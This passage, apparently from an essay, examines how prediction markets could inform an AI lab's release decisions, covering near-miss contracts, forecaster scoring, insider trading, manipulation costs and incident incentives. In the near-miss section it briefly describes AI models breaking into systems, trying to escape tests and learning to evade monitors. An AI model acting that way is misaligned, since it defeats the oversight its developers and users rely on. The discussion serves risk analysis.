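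In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on the same terms. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the same date.

The pessimist gains only by spending the money before the catastrophe. If a dollar in 2030 matters as much as a dollar today, Colbourn breaks even at a 50% chance of survival, because half of $500 is $250. People usually prefer money sooner, which makes the loan more attractive to the borrower. The last row of the table assumes the borrower values money 5% less for each year of delay.

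| | Yudkowsky, 2017 | Colbourn, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid now | $100 | $250 |
| Repaid in 2030, in today's money | $200 | $500 |
| Length of the bet | 13 years | 3.6 to 4 years |
| Interest rate above inflation | 5.5% | 19% to 21% |
| Break-even chance of survival, no discounting | 50% | 50% |
| Break-even chance of survival, 5% discounting | 94% | about 60% |

At a 5% discount rate, the 2017 terms would suit a borrower who saw a 6% chance of extinction by 2030, while the 2026 terms would suit only one who saw a chance of at least about 40%. But the terms don't reveal a borrower's belief unless the borrower's discount rate is also known.

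The lender's side of the bet is even less informative about the probability of extinction. If Caplan would otherwise have saved the money, extinction would wipe out the savings as well as the loan, so its probability doesn't affect which choice is better. Caplan calls the 2017 bet mainly a bet that inflation-adjusted interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends either.

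The risk of default makes the terms of these bets even harder to interpret. One reader thought the most important question was whether both sides would remember the bet and bother to settle it. A lender who would otherwise spend the money has a 57% chance of repayment if survival is 95% likely and an honest settlement is 60% likely. The chance is the same if survival is 60% likely and an honest settlement is 95% likely. Collateral would make repayment safer but defeat the purpose of the bet, because a borrower who had to lock up $500 to receive $250 would have less to spend before the catastrophe.

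People also accept such bets for other reasons. Yudkowsky wrote that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view about the odds. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, so he wanted Caplan to bet on survival. People who expect disaster also don't usually act eager to borrow, and Caplan has never met one who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. Fox says saving habits aren't clear evidence either, because most people who don't save for retirement are just careless.

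Repayment can also depend on what happens with AI. A reader of Caplan's 2017 post reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives.

For illustration, suppose a sponsor offers two one-year loans of $100 before Alder decides whether to release its model. One loan starts only if Alder releases the model, and the other only if Alder holds it back. No money changes hands before the decision, so there is nothing to refund. Borrowers bid the amount they would repay if humanity survives the year. Suppose the repayment on an ordinary loan is $105, and the highest bids are $106.05 for the release loan and $105.50 for the hold loan. If extinction risk explains the extra interest, the chances of survival are 105 / 106.05 = 99.0% with a release and 105 / 105.50 = 99.5% with a hold,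 so the release would add about half a percentage point of risk.

But borrowers would make the same bids if they thought they were half a percentage point more likely to default after a release, perhaps because the new model threatened their jobs. Someone who never intended to repay could outbid everyone. Adding lenders wouldn't help, since lenders who can ignore extinction would compete until both repayments fell to $105. The comparison would also have the same selection bias as any conditional market.

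### Tickets to a shelter

Hanson's solution is to trade something that stays valuable until close to the end. In *Refuge Markets*, he imagines a refuge in a mine with years of food and power, and a permanent population that includes expert hunter-gatherers. A ticket gives an amateur the right to stay there on particular dates, which would be useful even if money no longer were. Anyone inside when disaster strikes has a better chance of survival, so tickets should cost more when people expect a disaster.

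Ticket prices also depend on interest rates and people's wealth. *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each refuge with a resort that offers a similarly basic life but little protection. The disaster indicator is the number of resort tickets people will trade for one refuge ticket. Hanson also proposes conditional tickets, which are valid only if a government starts a certain programme. A lab's release could be the condition instead.

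Suppose that, if the lab withholds the model, a week at the resort costs $500 and a week in the refuge costs $600, so the indicator is 1.2. If the indicator is 1.3 for tickets conditional on a release, the premium for protection is 50% higher. That suggests a similar increase in the chance of disasters the refuge protects against, but it doesn't give the chance itself. A premium of $100 fits a 1-in-10,000 risk if a place in the refuge during a disaster is worth $1 million to the buyer, and a 1-in-100,000 risk if it is worth $10 million.

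The tickets miss disasters that no shelter can withstand. In this invented case, a release makes disaster likelier but also harder to hide from:

| | Hold | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster | 1% | 1.5% |
| Chance that the refuge saves its occupants | 50% | 30% |
| **Chance that a ticket saves its owner's life** | **0.5%** | **0.45%** |

The ticket price would fall slightly, even though the danger had risen by half. A refuge might protect people from an engineered pandemic, but perhaps not from an AI system trying to find them.

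Ticket holders also need time to reach the refuge, and someone has to let them in. One of Hanson's readers predicted that people in power would confiscate the tickets. Hanson replies in *Compare Refuge, Resort* that prices can still work as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour tickets. The comparison between policies goes wrong only if that chance depends on the policy. He would sell several tickets for each place, ranked by priority, to allow for people who don't arrive.

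The refuges would be expensive to build. Hanson cites a $2 million shelter that holds 36 people for four years, and he concedes that ticket sales wouldn't pay for the whole system. A lab could learn from the tickets whether buyers expected a release to increase the risk of survivable disasters, but a sponsor could find that out for less money.

### Betting on near misses

Armstrong prefers a market in near misses, survivable events that serve as evidence about much worse ones. His examples include a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and nuclear or biotechnology accidents. Because such events recur, traders who are too optimistic or too pessimistic regularly lose money. For AI, the obvious candidates are break-ins like those of 2026.

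Traders would learn much faster from these events. Suppose one forecaster expects 10 break-ins a year and another expects 20, and both treat break-ins as independent. If 20 happen in the first year, someone who began undecided should give the second forecaster a 98% chance of being closer to the truth. The same comparison could take centuries for rare catastrophes.

However, the market prices the number of near misses, and a board also needs to know how likely each one is to become a catastrophe. The two can move in opposite directions:

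| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses per year | 20 | 5 |
| Chance that each becomes a catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| **Annual risk of catastrophe** | **0.20%** | **0.25%** |

A lab could produce numbers like these without intending to deceive anyone. The simplest way to lower the count is to run fewer tests. If the lab trains its model on the break-ins that its monitors catch, the model may stop making clumsy attempts but keep making ones that the monitors miss. The lab could also disconnect its tests from the internet, which is a sensible precaution but doesn't change how the model behaves when a customer connects it again.

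An outside tester could prevent some of this by running the same number of tests on every model and keeping some of them secret. Traders would then bet on how often the model tried to break out under fixed conditions. The result would still cover only the dangers the tests could provoke.

Even an accurate count is a poor guide to the size of the worst events. *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe* discusses a model by the economists Pindyck and Wang, in which sudden shocks destroy part of an economy's capital. The chance of at least one shock that destroys more than a share *L* over *T* years is

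1 − exp[−*λT*(1 − *L*)<sup>*α*</sup>]

Here *λ* is the number of shocks per year, and a larger *α* means that big shocks are rarer compared with small ones. Pindyck and Wang inferred an *α* of 23.17 from financial and economic data. Other economists, Barro and Jin, had studied past economic contractions, and their results imply an *α* of 6.27 for falls in consumption. Hanson kept *λ* at 0.734 and calculated the chances over two centuries:

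| Capital destroyed | *α* = 23.17 | *α* = 6.27 |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 0.0016% | 85% |
| More than 80% | 1 in 100 trillion | 0.6% |

The number of shocks is the same in both columns, but the chance of losing half of all capital differs by a factor of more than 50,000. Hanson adds that the formula would miss any difference in pattern between very large and small disasters. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) finds that the severity of many types of disaster seems to follow a power law, a fixed relationship between size and frequency. Under that law, most of the expected harm from wars and earthquakes comes from extreme events that kill most people on Earth.

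Probably no such law connects AI incidents with extinction. A model breaking into a server to find test answers may have different causes from a model secretly planning against its developers, and the two behaviors may need different safeguards. Near misses are useful evidence about the first kind of danger but much weaker evidence about the second.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

A sponsor can also pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with strong forecasting records into two independent teams. Everyone forecasts the same quantity and earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to look for the truth, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

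A lab can use this method to ask forecasters directly for a causal probability. Karger and colleagues tell forecasters to assume that a policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. A lab could ask how likely extinction would be if it released its model tomorrow, regardless of what it would otherwise have decided. The forecasters can be paid without the lab carrying out any of the options, so it wouldn't need to decide any releases at random.

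But people can agree on an inaccurate answer. In an example from the paper, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious research. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Serious research is the only stable result if Anna always does the work, the others know that someone like her is taking part, everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer, and the prize is worth the effort.

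Karger and colleagues discuss four ways people might depart from this. People might leave out information that only they have, do too little work, collude with a friend on the other team, or expect the other team to be biased.

Expected bias matters for AI risk, where opinions differ widely. In the paper's model, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, and report a weighted average of their own estimate and the estimate they expect from others. Someone who believes the risk is 2%, expects others to say 1%, and gives the prize four times as much weight as the truth should report 1.2%.

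Private information is an even bigger problem for a lab. If each member of a 50-person team independently has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so the other team should take the article into account. But outsiders have almost no chance of finding a confidential test result, so an employee who knew the result would have a reason to ignore it. The lab would therefore have to show both teams the same evidence.

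Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win prizes for matching superforecasters' predictions, and another for matching the real outcomes. A control group had no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median score was −0.52 for the first group, −0.53 for the second and −0.34 for the control group. The first two scores were statistically indistinguishable. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against real outcomes.

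A second study, which began in the summer of 2020, had less reassuring results. Two teams of experienced forecasters estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths prevented in 2020. But the median forecast for 2021 with no new policy was about 110,000 deaths, and almost 317,000 people had died by 29 September. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a later survey, seven admitted that their reported forecasts had sometimes differed from their exact beliefs, although the differences were small on average.

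In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using the method to forecast extinction. They concede that it may bring only modest gains in information, limited to the next one to five years, but argue that even those would be very valuable. For a release, such a panel could estimate how much extinction risk the model adds and explain why. Neither the COVID-19 study nor the test on short-term questions shows that the panel's estimate would be right.

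### Markets that settle on their last forecast

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses a similar idea, but forecasters arrive one at a time and see the earlier forecasts before giving their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of ending. The last few people get a flat fee, and the sponsor scores everyone else against the final forecast. If the sponsor wants an average of 20 scored forecasters and five on flat fees, the chance of ending should be 1 in 25.

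Suppose one person changes the forecast from *q*₀ to *q*, and the final forecast is *r*. That person's score is

*r* × ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀))

If the sponsor pays $100,000 times the score, someone who raises an extinction forecast from 2% to 4% earns about $1,500 if the last forecast is 5% and loses about $630 if it is 2%.

Forecasters could try to mislead whoever comes next. Srinivasan and colleagues show how this could work under a simpler rule that pays for closeness to the next forecast. A person who believes an event has a 49% chance could report 99%, as if they had seen strong evidence. If the next person knows little, they will also say about 99%, and the first person will score much better than they would have with an honest report. Because of the flat fees, several people come between each scored forecaster and the final one. If those people bring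 enough evidence of their own, a false report has little effect on the last forecast.

The proof that honesty pays rests on five assumptions:

- Forecasters are rational and indifferent to financial risk, and everyone knows this.
- They start from the same beliefs about how the evidence relates to the outcome.
- Different pieces of evidence lead to different forecasts, so others can work out what a person has seen.
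- Each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's, given the true outcome.
- Everyone's evidence is at least somewhat informative, but nobody's is close to conclusive.

These requirements are hard to meet for AI risk. Experts often read the same papers, so their evidence overlaps. They also start from different beliefs, and *Carroll Mechanisms* concludes that such a market needs shared starting beliefs to be truthful.

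The amount of evidence required is also a problem. Srinivasan and colleagues use *δ* to measure how informative each forecaster's evidence is, from 0 (useless) to 1 (conclusive). Their bound on how far a false report could shift the expected final forecast is multiplied by (1 − *δ*) for each later forecaster. Suppose every possible piece of evidence has at least a 10% chance of appearing, whether or not the outcome occurs. To keep the shift below one percentage point, the formula requires 16 later forecasters if *δ* is 0.3, 52 if it is 0.1, and 538 if it is 0.01. Fewer may be enough in practice, but evidence about extinction is probably weak, and a one-point shift could be larger than the risk itself.

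Everyone could also give the same number regardless of what they know. That would be stable, but almost everyone would earn zero, which is less than they would expect to earn if everyone were honest. The proof leaves out the time and money that research takes, which reduce the advantage of honesty. Srinivasan and colleagues consider practical tests the most important next step.

An ordinary market that paid out at its own closing price would be much weaker. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls this a bubble with no underlying value, because traders would only have to guess what other traders will pay. The review describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. But traders had expected to be paid according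 to the real results, so the market's accuracy is not evidence that settling at the final prices works when traders know about it in advance.

*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes another alternative, in which traders submit evidence, a language model judges it, and the market can settle based on that evidence. This would give a board reasons as well as a price. But the model could misjudge the evidence, and the most important documents might still be inside the lab.

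### Using contracts on severe but survivable harm

A contract on a million deaths, such as Abaluck's, can settle on what really happens, because most traders would live to collect. It still has a gap. Extinction also kills more than a million people, but nobody collects, so the price covers only disasters with survivors. With invented figures, and assuming that survivors get paid in full and money keeps its value:

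| | Hold | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster that traders survive | 2% | 1% |
| Extinction | 1% | 3% |
| No disaster | 97% | 96% |
| **Price of the contract** | **2.0%** | **1.0%** |

The price is 2/99 without the release and 1/97 with it, because traders ignore outcomes where nobody survives to collect. The release therefore roughly halves the price even though it triples the risk of extinction. The error is small when extinction is much less likely than a disaster with survivors, but nobody can tell from the price whether it is.

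A lab would therefore need different methods for different questions before a release:

| Method | Question it could help answer |
|---|---|
| Bets paid in advance | Do pessimists accept worse loan terms if the lab releases the model? |
| Refuge tickets | Does a release make shelter more valuable? |
| Near misses | Will the model cause more incidents of a known kind? |
| Reciprocal scoring | How much extinction risk do informed forecasters think a release adds? |
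| Self-resolving market | Does a forecast change as people with separate evidence join? |
| Contract on a million deaths | Does a release make a disaster with survivors more likely? |

The most practical combination is a contract on near misses, another on severe but survivable harm, and a reciprocally scored panel on extinction. The contracts would reward traders for correctly forecasting events they could live to see, and near misses would show fairly soon which traders were right. The panel would cover the dangers the contracts leave out. If its estimate of extinction risk doubled while both contract prices stayed the same, the board should ask the panel which danger the traders had no reason to price.

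## Who may trade, and how a lab could distort the price

The people who know most about an unreleased model work at the lab that built it. If they trade, the price can reflect test results that outsiders haven't seen, which would remove much of the selection bias. But exchange rules, employment terms and the law often forbid trading on this kind of knowledge.

Kalshi's contract on a safety pause at xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI bars anyone with "material, non-public information" about the outcome from trading, according to the terms that Solflare reproduces. The terms also exclude employees of the "source agencies", but that means *The New York Times*, which Kalshi uses to verify the outcome, and not the labs. An Anthropic engineer could therefore trade under these rules unless they had inside information about a possible pause.

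### Insider trading and the law

Some insiders may be trading anyway. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them, according to The Information. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove the owners had inside information. If they did, their bets would have made the price a better forecast.

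The main economic argument against letting insiders trade is that other traders lose money to them. Anyone who posts offers loses whenever a better-informed person accepts one, and may respond by quoting worse prices or leaving. A subsidised market maker eases this problem because the sponsor covers part of the insiders' winnings in exchange for the information their trades reveal.

US authorities began to prosecute insider trading on prediction markets in 2026. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* describes a Google engineer who allegedly looked up confidential search rankings, placed more than 20 bets on them and made about $1.2 million. An army sergeant who helped plan the raid on Venezuela allegedly made over $400,000 from 13 bets connected to it. The sergeant's case was apparently the first insider trading case based on prediction market bets.

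Insiders will also find it harder to hide. A new Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) rule requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities, and a new reporting system starts on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). The rule may also deter an employee who hoped to warn the public through an anonymous bet.

Company policies on staff trading vary. Intelligize reports that the gunmaker Smith & Wesson forbids its staff to hold any event contract connected to the company. OpenAI's rule is more lenient, forbidding only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, but it still excludes the staff whose knowledge would improve the price most.

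A lab could permit its staff to trade. This might reduce their legal risk, because US commodities law generally punishes people for misusing information they had a duty to protect, and the lab would have released them from that duty. But the lab's permission wouldn't override an exchange's ban. The sponsor would have to persuade an exchange to write different terms, and outside traders would need to know they might be betting against the lab's staff.

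### Contracts on death and disaster

Even a market without insiders may need the CFTC's approval in practice. The commission can block a contract as contrary to the public interest if it involves war, terrorism, assassination, gaming, activity that breaks a federal or state law, or something similar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*. A contract does not fall under this list just because it involves death or disaster.

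In 2024, the CFTC proposed banning every contract in the listed categories, but it withdrew the proposal in February 2026. On 4 December, it approved a narrower rule, which takes effect 60 days after official publication. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, explains that a contract now "involves" a listed activity only if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. Even then, the CFTC must consider the public interest before banning the contract.

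The Alder draft could well face such a review because it pays out if a model breaks into an outside organisation's systems. Unauthorised access to computers is a federal crime, although it is unclear whether the law would treat a break-in that no human ordered as a crime. The contract would also pay out if a terrorist attack carried out with the model's help killed ten people. A contract on how often the model tries to escape from a sealed test would probably avoid the problem.

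Public opposition can also stop a market. The US government cancelled its planned Policy Analysis Market in 2003 after critics warned that terrorists could place misleading bets to distract from their real targets. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, point out that the market would not have allowed bets on where or when an attack would happen.

### Google's two internal markets

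A lab could avoid the exchanges' rules by running an internal market for prizes or play money. Google has run two such markets. The first, Prophit, opened in April 2005 and covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals, such as the number of Gmail users. Google showed the prices on its internal home page and gave away about $10,000 in prizes each quarter.

Prophit influenced at least one decision. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive, and staff bet heavily that it would fail again. A manager joked at a company meeting about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". The company then changed its plans for the role and filled it that quarter.

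*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) found that prices in Google's Prophit market beat the estimates of the experts who had helped write the questions. Traders were too optimistic about Google at first, but this bias had disappeared by the end of the period studied. Members of a project's team and their friends made 10% of the trades in markets on that project. They tended to take the optimistic side and didn't consistently make or lose money. Long-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. A lab should therefore invite staff from outside the model's own team to trade.

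That may conflict with secrecy. Google left some projects out of Prophit because too few people were allowed to know about them, and a lab would probably treat its most alarming test results the same way. Dan Schwarz, who built Google's second market, met this problem at the self-driving car company Waymo. In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, he describes showing safety forecasts to a vice-president, who said the forecasts would help divisions share information, then added that the division was trying to restrict such information.

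Google closed Prophit in 2011, after hopes of a public version had run into US gambling law. Schwarz started its successor, Gleangen, in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed a bet by late 2022. The managers who forecast how many computers Google's data centres would need mostly accepted that Gleangen would improve their accuracy, but they cared more about having a process that was transparent and easy to adjust.

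Gleangen's questions about AI were also the wrong ones. In 2022, it ran a contest on Google's own progress with language models, and six months later the success of ChatGPT alarmed Google's executives. Schwarz thinks forecasts about OpenAI and Microsoft would have received more of their attention and caused less trouble inside the company. AI labs could ask their staff to forecast how rivals' models will turn out, but the staff would have a motive to make the rivals look dangerous.

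Other companies have rarely kept internal markets for long. In *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland advised the lending company Upstart against starting one. They blame the cost of running a market, the difficulty of writing useful questions, and the embarrassment that candid forecasts cause, though they are less sure of these causes than of the fact that such markets fail to catch on. They also cite a review which found that experimental markets use public information much better than private information, and a lab would want an internal market mainly for the private information.

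Other cases are more encouraging. Yagudin and colleagues mention a market at Siemens that predicted a software project would miss its deadline while the company's planning tools still showed it could be met. According to Schwarz, an Anthropic employee announced in the summer of 2024 that the company had launched an internal market with a "focus on decision-makers".

### Ford's market on car features

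Ford's internal market is closer to a product decision. Employees in marketing, engineering and design bet on whether a possible feature, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner, would attract enough interest from a focus group at a given price. Each contract started at 50 cents. Ford combined the final price with the focus group's answer because focus groups are small and give noisy results. Ford later said trading helped persuade it to drop the vacuum cleaner and a bike carrier.

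Low and mid-range prices were much too high, as the Bronze Bull essay points out. Features that divided employees seem never to have reached the required level of interest, although their contracts often traded near 50 cents. The starting price doesn't explain this, because Cowgill and Zitzewitz found a very similar pattern when they looked only at later trades.

Selection bias, the essay's suggested cause, probably doesn't explain the high prices either. Cowgill and Zitzewitz call this a decision market, but they report that Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group and never cancelled any bets. Being tested was therefore no sign that a feature was good. Optimism about the company's ideas is a simpler explanation, and a lab's staff could be just as optimistic about their model.

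Ford later stopped using focus groups to settle the bets and paid traders according to the market's final price instead. Cowgill and Zitzewitz don't say why, but they note that focus groups are expensive. They call the new version a beauty contest because it had the usual weakness of a market that settles at its own closing price, which is that traders can profit by predicting what other traders will do. A lab might be tempted to make the same change if it found investigating incidents too slow or expensive.

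### What staff would risk, and who would see the price

Google's prizes were worth $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. An employee with $1 million of a lab's shares would lose $30,000 if a delayed launch lowered the share price by 3%. Employees who expected a disastrous incident might still prefer a delay, to protect both the public and their shares, but those who saw a moderate risk would have little financial reason to draw attention to it.

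Betting against a launch could also damage a career. In a small market, colleagues might guess who placed a large bet, especially if only a few people have seen the relevant test. The lab could hire an outside operator to keep the names secret, but staff would have to trust that operator. Managers also have something to lose, because if the internal price showed a 20% risk of an incident and one followed the release, they could no longer say that nobody had warned them.

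People outside the lab would see none of this unless the lab agreed to share it. A board might want the operator to send prices directly to its safety committee, so that executives can't filter them. A regulator could ask for the same access, or the lab could publish the internal price each week for traders in an outside market to use. Each step would make the price more useful but also give the lab's management more reason to influence it.

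### What it costs to move the price

Suppose an outside market shows a 6% risk of an incident if Alder releases its model, and 6% is correct. A sponsor runs an automated market maker with *b*, the liquidity setting, at $100,000. Someone who wants the launch to go ahead buys about 72,500 "no incident" contracts for $69,300, which cuts the displayed risk to 3%. If Alder releases the model and no incident follows, the contracts pay $72,500, for a profit of about $3,100. If an incident follows, the buyer loses the $69,300. The average result is

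0.94 × $3,100 − 0.06 × $69,300 = a loss of about $1,200

If the release is worth $10 million to Alder, the trade is worth its cost even if it raises the chance of a release by only 1 in 8,000. Increasing *b* to $7.7 million would raise the average cost to about $93,000, still less than 1% of the value of the release.

Hanson's reply is that when a manipulator pushes the price away from the truth, other people can profit by pushing it back, which gives them a reason to study the question. He made this argument with the economist Ryan Oprea in 2009, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz summarise it. For this to work, the people correcting the price need access to the relevant facts, permission to trade, enough money, and time to act before the decision.

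A release market may not meet these conditions. The insider ban excludes the people who could most easily tell that 3% was too low. It should also exclude Alder's executives, but not necessarily an investor who has no inside information and wants the launch to go ahead. Outsiders might take a large purchase as a sign that someone at the lab knows the model is safe, and leave the price where it is.

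Money is a serious problem for a competitor trying to make the risk look too large, but less of a problem for a manipulator trying to make it look too small. The table compares a push from 6% down to 3% with a push from 6% up to 12%, assuming that the model is released and the true risk is 6%.

| | Pushed down to 3% | Pushed up to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulator's average loss | $1,200 | $2,000 |
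| Stake needed to restore 6% | $3,100 | $69,300 |
| Average profit from restoring it | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| Average return on that stake | 38% | 2.9% |

The returns differ because anyone who sells a long shot has to put up most of the payout. If the money is tied up for a year, a 2.9% return is less than a bank account paying 4% would earn. A competitor's false alarm could therefore last even if everyone recognised it was false. The competitor may also get its money back through the refund exploit if the alarm succeeds.

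Last-minute manipulation is easier to prevent. A manipulator could place a large order minutes before the board checked the price, leaving other traders no time to respond. If the board instead used the price at a random moment on the final day, the manipulator would have to hold the price down all day, and other traders could profit by trading against each attempt.

### How markets recover from manipulation

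Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long a false price lasts on Manifold. They randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. They pushed the price up by five percentage points in the first group, pushed it down by five in the second, and left the third alone. The table shows the average price gap between the first two groups afterwards.

| Time since the bets | Gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
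| Immediately | 10 points |
| 1 week | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half the effect remained after two months, although the bets contained no information. The bets were also cheap, because Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market in which a five-point move would have cost more than 200 units of play money, then worth $2 as a donation to charity. A smaller experiment with a currency that traders could exchange for dollars gave broadly similar results.

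These markets were thin, with 27 traders each on average, and no important decision depended on them. A market on a famous lab's next model should attract more scrutiny. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders and more activity, and where Metaculus had the same question. The Metaculus result suggests that a sponsor could protect the price inexpensively by publishing an independent panel's forecast next to it, so that traders can compare the two.

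Earlier studies disagree about whether manipulators can distort market prices. When the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and then cancelled them, the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. But bettors see new races every day and learn the results almost immediately, and people who trade on AI incidents have neither advantage. Manipulators didn't make prices less accurate in a laboratory experiment by Hanson and colleagues, but they made prices useless in another by Cary Deck and colleagues.

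### When decision makers suspect manipulation

Decision makers can ignore a price even when it is accurate. For *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan ran 196 short markets with students at the University of Exeter. In each market, eight traders had clues that together identified which of three possible situations was real. Four managers then saw the prices and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 points for the right policy, lost 400 for a wrong one, and earned 100 for keeping the status quo.

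In some markets, two of the traders were manipulators, who would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a particular wrong policy. In half the sessions, everyone knew whether manipulators were present. In the other half, everyone except the potential manipulators knew only that there was a 50% chance they were present.

| | No manipulators, and everyone knows | No manipulators, but people are unsure | Manipulators, and everyone knows | Manipulators, but people are unsure |
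|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest price was on the real situation | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Managers' votes that followed the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Markets in which the right policy won | 93% | 76% | 59% | 43% |

The second column shows the effect of suspicion alone. The prices were as reliable as in the first column, but managers followed them less often. A manager who always followed the highest price would have earned 374 points on average. The managers' actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less.

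With manipulators present, following the highest price would still have earned more on average than keeping the status quo. The managers did worse than the status quo because many of them voted against the market. A board that suspects manipulation should therefore be careful about assuming the opposite of what the price indicates.

The experiment was much simpler than a release decision, since each market lasted two minutes and the traders' combined clues always gave the answer. But it suggests that a lab that dislikes a price could discredit it without trading, by persuading its directors that a competitor might have manipulated it. Choo and colleagues suggest restricting who can trade and telling decision makers about the restrictions, which could reduce both manipulation and suspicion. It would be difficult for a release market to do this without excluding the people who know about the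 model.

### Profiting from an incident

A contract on incidents pays its holders if an incident occurs, so it can reward a person for causing harm. With *b* at $100,000, a trader could spend about $16,100 to push the price from 6% to 20%, and would gain about $120,400 if an incident followed the release. Under the Alder draft, one break-in would be enough to trigger the payout. Someone at the lab could leave a known flaw unfixed rather than arrange the break-in themselves.

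Staff who buy incident contracts are paid if harm occurs, but the lab can't solve this by letting them bet only that nothing will happen. An employee who has found a flaw needs to buy incident contracts for the price to reflect it. Staff who bet on safety would also have a reason to keep quiet about an incident.

A limit on how many contracts each person can hold would reduce the temptation to cause an incident for profit. With a limit of 1,000 contracts, nobody could collect more than $1,000, which is little reward for a serious crime. But the limit would also apply to honest experts, who might then decide the research isn't worth doing. The new identity rules should make it harder to get around the limit by opening several accounts. The contract could also cancel the winnings of anyone who helped cause the incident, although investigators might not identify them in time.

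It would be better to let staff bet on something that settles without anyone being hurt, such as an outside tester's sealed verdict on the model. An employee who knew of a flaw could then profit by revealing it before the release. The lab would still have to stop employees from tampering with the test. It could also pay employees to report flaws directly, so that the safety team gets the details as well as the market price.

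### Leaks and rival labs

Prices can reveal information that nobody has published. Competitors may have learned from the bets on GPT-5.2 that a launch was close. If the price of a contract on break-ins jumped from 6% to 20% in an afternoon, outsiders could guess that the lab had just found something alarming. Criminals might then try to steal the model or get early access to it. From a more specific contract, such as one on whether the model can break into a particular operating system, they could also learn where to look for flaws.

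The sponsor can reduce the danger by using contracts that combine many kinds of harm and leaving the most sensitive questions to a small group of cleared forecasters. It could also delay publishing the prices or show them only to the board and regulators. But secrecy makes manipulation easier, because outsiders can't see a distorted price and correct it.

A competitor might distort the price to delay a rival's launch, since a delay of a few weeks could be worth far more than the competitor would lose by trading. The contract could exclude other labs and their staff, and require anyone with a large position to tell the operator who they are and what they stand to gain from the decision. A determined competitor could still trade through an investor or a friend. Paying interest on stakes would make such trades less effective, because other traders would have more reason to correct the price.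 At Kalshi's 3.5% rate, someone who corrects the false 12% price gives up only half a percentage point compared with a bank account paying 4%, so the 2.9% return becomes worth having.
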